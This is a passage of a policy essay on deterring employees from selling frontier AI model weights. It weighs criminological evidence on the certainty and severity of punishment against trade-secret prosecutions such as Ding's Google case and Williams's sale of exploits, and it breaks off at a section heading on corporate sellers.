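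A person who faced an extra month in prison for reoffending had also served one month less, and time in prison can make people more or less likely to reoffend. Open Philanthropy guesses that deterrence explains much of the result, but the data don't show how much each effect contributed. The threat was also unusually personal, since each released prisoner could work out how many months he would have to serve. Most offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency. An AI company could easily make its threat just as personal by telling each employee with access to the weights exactly what he would face for selling them.

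### More police

In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud changed much less. Nagin treats this as good evidence of the effect of police on crime, because the arrests were not a response to the crime rate. A secret sale of model weights has more in common with fraud than with robbery, and street policing does little to prevent either fraud or such a sale.

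More recent studies use smaller changes in policing. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied the area around the National Mall in Washington between March 2002 and July 2003, when the government raised its terrorism alert level four times. Police presence reportedly rose by half during the alerts, and crime fell significantly. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses produced half of all calls to the police. They roughly doubled patrols at some of these places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

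These effects are not much larger than the effects of longer sentences. Doubling the patrols in Minneapolis reduced crime calls by about as much as doubling a long sentence would reduce arrests on Helland and Tabarrok's figures. A survey that Open Philanthropy uses puts the elasticity of crime with respect to policing at −0.35, about three times the figure for three strikes. Neither number is an elasticity with respect to detection probability, because doubling patrols need not double an offender's chance of arrest. The case for certainty in street crime depends less on the size of the effect than on the consistent evidence that police reduce crime and the expense of keeping thousands of people in prison for longer. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively suggest on this basis that governments could reduce crime by moving money from prisons to police.

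Nagin attributes most of the effect to police acting as sentinels, whose visible presence prevents crimes. He finds little evidence that faster responses or better investigations raise the chance of arrest by much. The closest equivalent for model weights is probably a control that employees notice while handling the files, such as needing a colleague's approval for access. Such a control makes theft harder as well as riskier, so it would be difficult to say how much of its effect was deterrence.

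### Swift and short penalties

Some criminologists think that a mild penalty deters well if it comes quickly and almost every time. The best-known test is HOPE, a probation programme that Judge Steven Alm developed in Hawaii. Before HOPE, probationers there had missed or failed as many as ten drug tests before anyone told the court. Under HOPE, they had to phone a hotline every morning and come in for a test that day if their assigned colour was announced. Those who failed or missed a test usually saw a judge within 72 hours and went straight to jail for a short stay.

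Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the programme in a randomised trial of 493 probationers. After a year, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, compared with 46% among those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also spent about half as many days behind bars, although the programme was quicker to jail them. Similar schemes had started in 28 states by 2015, according to NIJ's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*.

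Trials elsewhere did not reproduce the results. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues ran randomised trials with about 1,500 people at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Daniel O'Connell and colleagues ran another with 384 people in Delaware. The table gives the results as Open Philanthropy reports them, with ordinary probation first and the HOPE programme second.

| Outcome | Hawaii, 12 months | Four sites, 650 days | Delaware, 18 months |
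|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 47% → 21% | 44% → 40% | 56% → 53% |
| Probation revoked | 15% → 7% | 22% → 26% | 21% → 30% |

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the failure. The four sites had competed to take part. They sanctioned most violations, and most sanctions came within three days of the hearing. Kleiman thought the trials imposed too rigid a design on local officials. Alm blamed departures from his model, and added that HOPE had always combined sanctions with treatment and rewards for good behaviour. If he is right, the original trial is weaker evidence for swift punishment. Even in Hawaii, the difference in new arrests had shrunk to 47% against 42% after 76 months, although by then about a third of the comparison group had joined the programme.

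In a smaller experiment in New Jersey, a credible threat of jail made people more likely to pay their court debts. David Weisburd and colleagues studied 198 probationers who owed money to the courts and seemed able to pay. Of those who got a notice threatening jail, 39% paid in full, compared with 13% of those the probation office handled as usual. Adding community service and help with finding work made no further difference. Nagin concludes from this that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant, though it need not be harsh.

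The speed of punishment has been studied less than its certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure. Its effect is unclear even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person who is sure to go to prison may want to get it over with. For a seller of weights, the only penalty likely to come within days is suspension or dismissal by the employer. The HOPE probation program also depended on frequent tests that revealed violations at once, and no comparable test exists for an employee who copies a model once and says nothing about it.

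### Employees and taxpayers

The people in these studies differ from AI engineers in ways that probably matter. Open Philanthropy suggests that most people who commit crimes have few other options because of poverty, addiction or mental illness. Experiments with people in ordinary jobs are rarer and involve much smaller offences.

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, worked with a company whose employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. The employees earned more if they recorded more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company checked by phoning some of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported back to staff, so monitoring looked stricter in some places than in others.

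Where monitoring seemed to weaken, a significant fraction of the employees cheated more, as an economist would expect, but a substantial fraction did not respond at all. Their responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them. The same may well be true at an AI company, where monitoring matters most for employees with a grievance. A company that monitors its staff in a way they find insulting could therefore lose some of the benefit.

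In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by staff. Theft that the software could identify fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of this came from existing staff changing their behavior rather than from thieves leaving, which suggests that a good deal of workplace theft depends on opportunity.

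*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) reports the largest experiment, which covered more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent some taxpayers letters saying either that they would certainly be audited or that they had a 50% chance of it. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or bank had already reported, and neither the audits nor the letters changed it.

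Danish taxpayers with a salary hardly cheated, probably because a false return would contradict a document the tax authority already held. An AI company can create a similar independent record by having people who don't use the weights keep its access logs. But unlike a bank statement, which directly proves that a tax return is false, an access log only proves that an employee opened the files, which may be part of his job.

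All three studies varied the chance of detection but not the penalty. So they show that ordinary working people respond to monitoring, but not that monitoring works better than a heavier penalty would.

### Results that favour severity

Information security researchers have compared the two using surveys. In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) gave 269 computer users at eight companies short scenarios in which an employee broke the rules, for example by looking at data without permission. Respondents judged how likely the employee was to be caught and how severe the punishment would be, and said whether they would do the same. Perceived severity reduced the intention to misuse systems more than perceived certainty did. Awareness of security policies, training and computer monitoring also reduced this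 intention by raising people's estimates of the sanctions.

Later meta-analyses of such studies suggest that sanctions have a real but limited effect. Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel (2019) found that sanctions predicted behaviour better when the misconduct was malicious, as selling weights is, than when it was careless. W. Alec Cram and colleagues (2019) pooled 95 papers and found that employees' attitudes and personal norms predicted compliance better than punishment did.

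These surveys measure what people say they would do in imaginary situations, mostly involving offences that would lead to a reprimand or, at worst, dismissal. A person tempted by several million dollars may behave differently, and is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using small amounts of real money. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Lana Friesen (2012) had participants decide whether to comply with a rule when they knew the chance of inspection and the fine. She then raised either the chance or the fine, increasing the expected penalty by the same amount in either case. Raising the fine deterred more people than raising the chance of inspection. This contradicts most of the research on street crime, but Friesen thinks it is broadly what one should expect from people who dislike risk.

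### Why the findings differ

What the participants stood to lose explains much of the disagreement. A laboratory fine is due at once, so participants do not discount it as they would the tenth year of a prison sentence. They also lose only money, since their families and employers will never hear of the fine. Impatience and the wider consequences of a conviction are the main reasons a risk-averse person might fear certainty more than severity, and neither applies to a laboratory fine. Participants still dislike large losses, which makes severity matter more.

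Outside the laboratory, a person can lose his job, his standing and some of his friends just by being arrested. Nagin suggests that these losses may far exceed the legal penalty, and that they depend more on whether the offender is exposed than on the sentence that follows. Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called the fear of such losses the "fear of arrest". An engineer whose employer catches him loses his career even if no court convicts him, so a longer sentence adds fairly little to what he already has to fear.

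Nagin also argues that the deterrent effect of an extra year falls as sentences grow, so going from no jail to a few weeks may change behaviour a great deal, while going from ten years to twenty changes little. This fits the New Jersey debtors, who responded to the prospect of a short stay in jail, and the Californians, who hardly responded to a very large increase in penalties. It may also explain the surveys of employees, because reprimand and dismissal are both at the low end of the scale, where added severity should still have a strong effect.

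The range of detection probabilities matters just as much. H. Laurence Ross, who studied drink-driving laws in several countries, thought severity matters less when certainty is low. Finland raised its maximum sentence for drink-driving from two years to four in 1950, and to eight for fatal accidents in 1957, without an obvious fall in accidents. Few drivers expected the police to stop them, so they had little reason to care about the sentence. Participants in an experiment like Friesen's know they may well face inspection, so the size of the fine matters to them.

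Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US military research project, cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's idea that the risk of being caught may have little or no influence on behaviour below a threshold of around 30%. If that were true of illicit weight sales, a company that raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 15% would add almost no deterrence, but one that raised it from 25% to 40% might add a lot. I would not rely heavily on the exact figure, because it comes from research on ordinary crime.

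 Someone who would lose a whole career might take even a 10% chance seriously.

### Perceived risk

Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, warned that even if perceptions of risk influence crime, policy can deter only if it can change those perceptions. It is unclear whether policy can do this. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence theory, lists several studies that compared people's estimates with official figures, and concludes that none found any relationship between the two.

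That is a little too strong. One of the studies it lists, by Lance Lochner (2007), found that young men's estimates of their chance of arrest rose with local arrest rates, although other things influenced them much more. The men changed their estimates in response to their own and their siblings' experiences, and lowered them after committing crimes without being arrested. News of strangers' arrests had little effect. Even accurate beliefs may not explain much behaviour. In research on drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

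Publicity can raise the perceived risk of getting caught above the true risk, but usually not for long. In October 1967, Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, and the new law was heavily publicized. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. Ross argued that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of getting caught and then learned better. In 1970 the police gave only one breath test for every two million miles driven.

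A seller of weights has fewer chances to learn this way than someone who drives drunk every week and notices that nobody stops him. An employee's exaggerated belief in the company's monitoring might therefore last longer than the British drivers' fear of the breath test. The engineers who build and run the monitoring are an exception because they know what it misses, and some of them are likely to also have access to the weights.

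Monitoring can deter theft only if people know about it, though secret monitoring can still catch thieves. In the call-centre experiment, employees reacted to the false pledges that the company told them about, but couldn't react to those it kept secret. A company that wants to deter sales therefore has to tell its staff that it records access to the weights and investigates anything unusual. It can keep the details secret to protect the system. Staff also need to hear about past cases. If the company quietly dismisses an employee for copying files, it avoids embarrassment, but his colleagues learn nothing about the risk of being caught.

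### A single theft by a well-paid employee

Some of the conditions that make certainty an effective deterrent to street crime apply even more strongly to the sale of weights. Police in Minneapolis could concentrate on a small share of addresses. The complete weights of a frontier model sit on a limited number of machines, and the company decides how many people can reach them. Raising the chance of detection is much easier for a hundred employees than for a city. These employees would also lose a great deal from exposure alone, whatever a court later decides. And selling weights is a crime committed for money and with some forethought, a kind that Tyler thinks can be deterred.

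Restaurant theft, false pledges and failed drug tests also differ from the sale of model weights because they happen repeatedly, which gives even a weak detection system many chances to catch an offender. If a restaurant notices half of all thefts, a waiter who steals five times has a 97% chance of getting caught at least once. Someone who sells a model once would face only a 50% chance at the same detection rate. A company also learns from repeated small offences how well its monitoring works, but one that has never discovered a theft of weights can't tell whether its staff are honest or its monitoring is poor.

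The gains in these studies were also much smaller. A false pledge was worth very little to the person who recorded it, and the restaurant staff were taking small sums. No experiment has offered anyone $10 million to break the rules, and an employee who stops padding his figures when the boss is watching might still accept that sum. A seller paid that much may expect never to need another job, which removes many of the informal consequences of being caught that make likely detection a stronger deterrent than a larger penalty.

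Cost is a strong argument against long sentences for street crime, but it hardly applies here. California held thousands of people under its three-strikes law, at about $47,000 per prisoner in 2010. Even if courts convicted ten people a year of selling weights, keeping them in prison for another decade would cost very little compared with the value of a single frontier model. A longer sentence would be worthwhile if it deterred even one sale in a generation. But nobody has shown that it would, and the evidence on long sentences gives little reason to expect much from raising a ten-year maximum to twenty.

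The difference between no prison and a few years in prison is more likely to matter. An employee who believes his company would rather settle quietly expects to lose only his job, and a large enough payment would make up for that. The credible prospect of prison may deter him more than further improvements in monitoring, if he already thinks he is reasonably likely to be caught.

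## Trade-secret prosecutions and the sentences employees receive

Employees who steal trade secrets in the United States face up to ten years in prison for each count, but courts usually impose months or a few years. Nobody seems to have stood trial for selling the weights of a frontier model. The most comparable defendants took chip designs, car technology or hacking tools, and their sentences give some indication of what a seller of weights might get. Court records are much less informative about the chance of getting caught, because they include only thefts that were noticed, reported and prosecuted.

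### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes files on the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges did not concern model weights. Prosecutors said he transferred 1,255 documents in all, totalling about 14,000 pages, and they treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

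Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Ding's presentation of his start-up to investors in China exposed him. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 after learning of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By then, about a year and a half had passed since his first upload, and he had also downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning. Someone selling files to a single buyer would not need to pitch to investors, so a company might take even longer to catch a discreet seller.

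Prosecutors charged Ding with theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the indictment to cover seven categories of trade secret, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. They also said that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

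The argument about access would probably be even weaker in a case about weights, provided the developer actually restricts access to them. A company that lets thousands of employees copy its best model makes theft easier and gives the thief a defence.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

To convict Ding on the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that when he took the files, he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss those counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused because the statute does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

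Most of the prosecutors' evidence of Ding's intent dated from after he finished uploading in April 2023. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also pointed to his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

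The government argued that Ding had planned from the start to work with the Chinese state to make his company succeed. It also argued that downloading the files in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime, and that he was certainly courting officials by then. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

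On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The lawyers Adams and Brown attribute the result to timing and to Ding's ineptitude (*United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, 2026).

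ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction. The government can appeal the acquittal because a jury had already found him guilty, so a successful appeal would restore that verdict without a second trial.

The timing problem would rarely arise if someone sold weights to a foreign government, because the espionage statute also covers delivering a secret without authorisation. An engineer who copied a model in April and sold it to a ministry in October would commit the offence in October, and the identity of the buyer would be strong evidence of his intent. In Ding's case, The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody.

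A sale through a private company or a broker is harder to prosecute as espionage, because the seller can say he thought he was dealing with a Chinese business rather than the Chinese government. If the jury or the judge believes him, he faces only the theft charge. A seller therefore has a reason not to ask who the final customer is, although prosecutors can argue that he knew anyway.

### A year less a day

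After the verdict, The Washington Times (2026) added up the maximum prison terms and got 70 years for the theft counts and 105 for espionage. Such totals are misleading because judges usually let the terms for a single scheme run at the same time. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The prison term was about 1.4% of the maximum on the counts that remained.

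The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). Either amount is small compared with a Google engineer's annual pay.

Ding's sentence is one day short of a year, which may help him more than it appears to. He is a Chinese national, and US immigration law treats theft as a much more serious offence if the sentence is at least one year. However, he cannot earn time off for good conduct, because federal prisoners can do so only on sentences longer than a year.

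The short term is probably due in part to how federal courts measure theft. Judges start from advisory guidelines, which recommend a range based largely on the loss that the victim suffered or the thief intended. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show he intended it to lose anything. They put the range at zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They could also cite Judge Chhabria's findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. In the acquittal ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

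Those are good reasons for leniency towards Ding, but a lenient sentence does less to deter others. Federal law tells judges to consider whether a sentence will deter other people. An engineer at another AI company who follows the case in the news will remember that a man took more than a thousand confidential documents from Google and got less than a year, but is unlikely to remember that the judge thought him incompetent.

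The same guidelines could produce a far longer sentence for selling weights. Under the loss table the US Sentencing Commission adopted in 2015, a loss above $550 million raises the recommended range for a first offender from at most six months to more than 15 years, before the statutory maximum limits it. The guidelines let a judge estimate the loss on a trade secret from the cost of developing it. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, that method would justify a sentence at or near the maximum, even if the buyer never ran the model. The defence would answer, as Ding's lawyers did, that the owner still has everything it had before. A judge could accept either argument, so a seller can't know which one will prevail.

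The case was also slow, and only Ding's employer could have punished him quickly. More than four years passed between his first upload and his sentence, two and a half of them after the first indictment. Chhabria let Ding stay out of custody after the verdict because he considered him neither dangerous nor likely to flee.

### Other American sentences

Ding's term is fairly short but not unusual. The table compares it with those of three other engineers who stole trade secrets from American employers.

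| Defendant | What he took | Prison | Fine | Restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Files on self-driving cars | 120 days | None | $146,984 |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Files on AI supercomputers | A year less a day | $2,500 or $25,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Files on self-driving cars | 18 months | $95,000 | $756,499 |
| Chenguang Gong, defence research | Files on missile detection | 46 months | $100,000 | $77,408 |

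Zhang got a lower sentence partly because he had helped prosecutors. The Justice Department announced that Gong transferred more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. Some offenders serve no further time after sentencing. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man in Arizona who joined a conspiracy to steal semiconductor designs was sentenced to time served.

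Levandowski, a star of Google's self-driving car project who later worked for Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His lawyers asked for home confinement, but Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months because he thought home confinement would encourage every brilliant engineer of the future to steal trade secrets. Alsup let him delay his prison term because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. The pardon could weaken the deterrent for talented employees with influential friends.

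The closest parallel to a seller of weights is Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris who ran Trenchant, a unit that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight software exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency and the promise of more. His employer put its loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. That month the State Department also sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliated company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes these sanctions, which were the first action under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft.

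Like weights, exploits are files that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Williams sold them repeatedly, and his victim could put its loss in the tens of millions. He got more than seven times Ding's sentence for the same basic offence, even though he was not convicted of economic espionage. That suggests a completed sale of valuable weights would bring years in prison rather than months. One case is weak evidence, though, and the court might have punished Williams harshly mainly because he was supplying a Russian broker with tools that could be used as weapons.

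For the illustrative engineer with a $10 million offer, a sentence like Williams's instead of Ding's lowers the break-even detection probability from about 50% to 31%. He may not know which sentence to expect. If he compares himself with Ding, the Google engineer, rather than with Williams, he will expect the shorter one.

A conviction for economic espionage doesn't guarantee a long sentence. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, got more than 15 years in 2010 for keeping aerospace documents for China. But Hao Zhang got 18 months in 2020 for stealing designs for wireless chips, and Xiaoqing Zheng got two years in 2023 for conspiring to steal turbine technology from General Electric. So the failure of the espionage counts against Ding probably reduced his expected sentence by less than the fall in the maximum from 175 years to 70 suggests.

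### How many prosecutions there are

The US government brings few trade-secret cases. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by law professor Andrew Kim, covers 136 Economic Espionage Act cases with 187 individual defendants from 1997 to 2015. His later study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, extended the count to 190 cases and 276 defendants up to 2020. That is about eight cases a year, although tens of millions of US employees know confidential information.

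Private trade-secret lawsuits are far more common than prosecutions. Companies have filed more than a thousand a year in federal court since Congress let them sue there in 2016. For most defendants, the worst result is an order to pay damages and stop using the information. An employee who asks a lawyer what usually happens to people who take files to a new job will therefore hear mostly about civil settlements.

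Most of the people charged were convicted. In Kim's first study, about one in five defendants with Asian names was never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with about one in ten of those with Western names. Sentences averaged 25 months for people with Chinese names and 11 months for those with Western names. Kim sees signs of bias in these figures. Names are a rough guide to ancestry, and the cases may have differed in seriousness, but if Kim is even partly right, the penalty an engineer should expect depends partly on his ancestry.

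Cases under the Act also involve foreign beneficiaries less often than its title suggests. In the longer study, 46% of defendants allegedly acted to benefit people or organisations in China, and 42% to benefit Americans. In both groups, prosecutors accused many defendants only of theft, without alleging that a government was involved. A frontier AI company that watched only for foreign spies would overlook an engineer who takes trade secrets to a local competitor.

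Average sentences from these studies are a fairly poor guide to the sentence someone would receive for selling model weights. The studies mix salesmen who took customer lists with engineers who took weapons designs, and few of the secrets can have been worth as much as a frontier model. The average is between one and two years, far below the statutory maximum of ten, and is probably more useful as a measure of what employees in general have learned to expect.

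### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean courts have been lenient in industrial technology cases, even though the country's largest companies make memory chips that Chinese rivals want to copy. In 2021, courts gave first-instance judgments in 33 cases under the law on industrial technology. They acquitted the defendants in 20 cases, suspended the sentence in nine and sent someone to prison in only two, according to figures that the Federation of Korean Industries published in 2023. For trade secrets leaked abroad, the average sentence in 2022 was 14.9 months. This is close to the American pattern.

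The federation lobbied for tougher punishment and largely got it. From July 2024, new sentencing guidelines allowed up to 18 years in prison for leaking legally designated "national core technology". In February 2025 a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing the company's memory-chip manufacturing process to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. It also fined him 200 million won (about $140,000), much less than a Chinese chipmaker can offer an experienced engineer.

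It is too early to tell whether the longer sentences deter anyone. Korean police handled nine cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021 and 27 in 2024. Leaks may have become more common, or the police may have caught more of them because they were giving the problem much more attention. The increase also began before the new guidelines, so it is little evidence of whether longer sentences work.

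In 2025, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC noticed during routine monitoring that files on its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced, were being accessed in unusual ways. In August, prosecutors charged three engineers under a national-security law with heavier penalties than ordinary trade-secret law. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies it with chipmaking equipment, and prosecutors accused him of getting former colleagues to share secrets so that his new employer could win more orders. They sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years for the three engineers.

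In December 2025 prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary and sought a fine of NT$120 million, about $4 million, for failing to prevent the theft. Such charges give companies a reason to watch what new recruits bring with them. American law can punish a company that knowingly receives stolen secrets, but an employer whose new engineer arrives with someone else's weights may be able to claim it didn't know. The proposed fine is trivial for a company of Tokyo Electron's size, so the embarrassment of a trial in its most important customer's home country was probably the greater threat.

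TSMC's case gives more hope for detection than Google's. TSMC found the access through its own monitoring, whereas Google acted against Ding after he had publicised his company. An AI developer also has few secrets to watch, so it could monitor them in the same way.

### The recorder at OpenAI

A more recent arrest shows how quickly a company can act when an insider leaves physical evidence. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The company said it used its own models to examine the device and identify the employee who had planted it a few days earlier. Staff then installed a camera, and the FBI said it filmed an engineer entering the room and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

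The complaint also alleges that the engineer had no authority to use the room but appeared near it nearly a dozen times in September (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). It further alleges that days before the arrest, OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder next to his wallet and identification.

These accusations are unproved, and the engineer had entered no reported plea by mid-October. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him and have given no motive. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with intercepting, or attempting to intercept, spoken communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years.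 Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court has kept him in custody.

If the allegations are true, the use of a hidden recorder had a lot to do with how quickly the investigation moved. A recorder stays where it was put until its owner returns for it, so OpenAI had a device to examine and a place to watch. Someone who copies weights doesn't need to come back, so a company's success in a hidden-recorder case is weak evidence of how well it would handle a theft of files.

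The publicity may be the more useful deterrent. OpenAI announced publicly that it had found the device and traced it to one employee within days, and its staff also learned that the company refers such matters to the FBI. An engineer who had assumed that his employer would prefer a quiet resignation has reason to reconsider, whatever the court decides about this defendant.

### Thefts that never reach a court

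Neither Google's slow discovery nor OpenAI's fast one shows what share of thieves get caught. Suppose insiders commit *N* thefts a year. Companies discover a fraction *d* of them and report a fraction *r* of those, and prosecutors bring charges in a fraction *q* of the reported cases. The number of prosecutions in the yearly statistics is then *N* × *d* × *r* × *q*.

US prosecutors bring about eight trade-secret cases a year. That number could come from 16 thefts, half of which lead to charges, or from 800 thefts, 1% of which do. Court records cover only the thefts that are prosecuted, so we can't tell from them whether theft is rare and usually detected or common and hardly ever detected. A rise in prosecutions is just as ambiguous, as the Korean figures show.

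Companies have several reasons to keep *r* low. A report to the police can become public and alarm customers and investors. A trial takes up senior engineers' time, and although judges can seal documents, the owner still has to explain its secrets to lawyers, experts and jurors. The evidence may be strong enough to dismiss an employee but too weak for a criminal court. An AI company might also worry that admitting to a leak would lead the government to impose new restrictions. In a 2014 survey by *CSO* magazine, the US Secret Service, Carnegie Mellon University and the accounting firm PwC, organisations said they handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police.

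At least one AI company has kept a theft from the public. In July 2024 Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker was an outsider and did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no customer or partner information had been stolen. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The incident was missing from every public count for more than a year, and it became known only because someone spoke to a reporter.

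Deterrence weakens when companies don't report thefts. If an engineer believes his company would report only one theft in four, a 40% chance of discovery means only a 10% chance of facing prosecutors.

The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. Ding promoted his start-up in public, and Chhabria thought his theft was feeble. Careful thieves are less likely to appear in the records, so the methods and mistakes of convicted employees are a biased guide to how insiders behave. Their motives are unrepresentative too. Founders appear often because a new company has to display its technology, while an employee who sold secrets once and stayed in his job may never appear.

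Companies that have never caught anyone can still estimate *d* by testing themselves. An AI developer could ask trusted staff to try to remove harmless decoy files, without warning the people who monitor access, and count how many attempts the monitors notice. If they caught 12 of 20, the best estimate would be 60%, although with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The estimate would probably be too high, because the testers would lack a thief's motivation and months of preparation, but it would still be better evidence than an empty court record.

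### Whether stronger laws reduce theft

The missing cases also make it hard to tell whether tougher trade-secret law reduces theft. Researchers can observe only reports and prosecutions, and a stronger law gives owners more reason to report thefts because they have more to gain from a case. Recorded theft could therefore rise even if actual theft fell.

Economists have mostly studied other effects of trade-secret law. Ivan Png, in *Law and Innovation* (2017), used differences in when American states adopted a uniform trade-secrets statute. He found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending among larger companies and in high-technology industries. Companies may have spent more because they expected to lose fewer secrets, or only because they expected to win more lawsuits after losing them.

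Stronger protection also has drawbacks. Some American courts let an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor if he would inevitably use the employer's secrets there, even without proof that he took anything. Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) found that this doctrine reduced innovation. It restricts honest employees as well as thieves, and it would do little to stop someone who sells weights without planning to join the buyer.

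Both studies concern civil law, which works mainly through damages and court orders. Neither tests whether a longer prison term would stop an employee from selling a secret. Judges could impose several years in prison for selling weights under the current maximum, if companies reported what they found and prosecutors could show what the model cost to build.

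## When the seller is a company

Companies can also make illicit transfers, but they cannot be imprisoned, so the longer sentences that might deter an engineer have no direct effect on his employer. A developer might sell its own model without a required export licence. A cloud provider that lawfully holds a copy might pass it on without the owner's consent. A rival that knowingly buys stolen weights also commits an offence, and few thefts would be profitable without such buyers.

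### Who bears the fine

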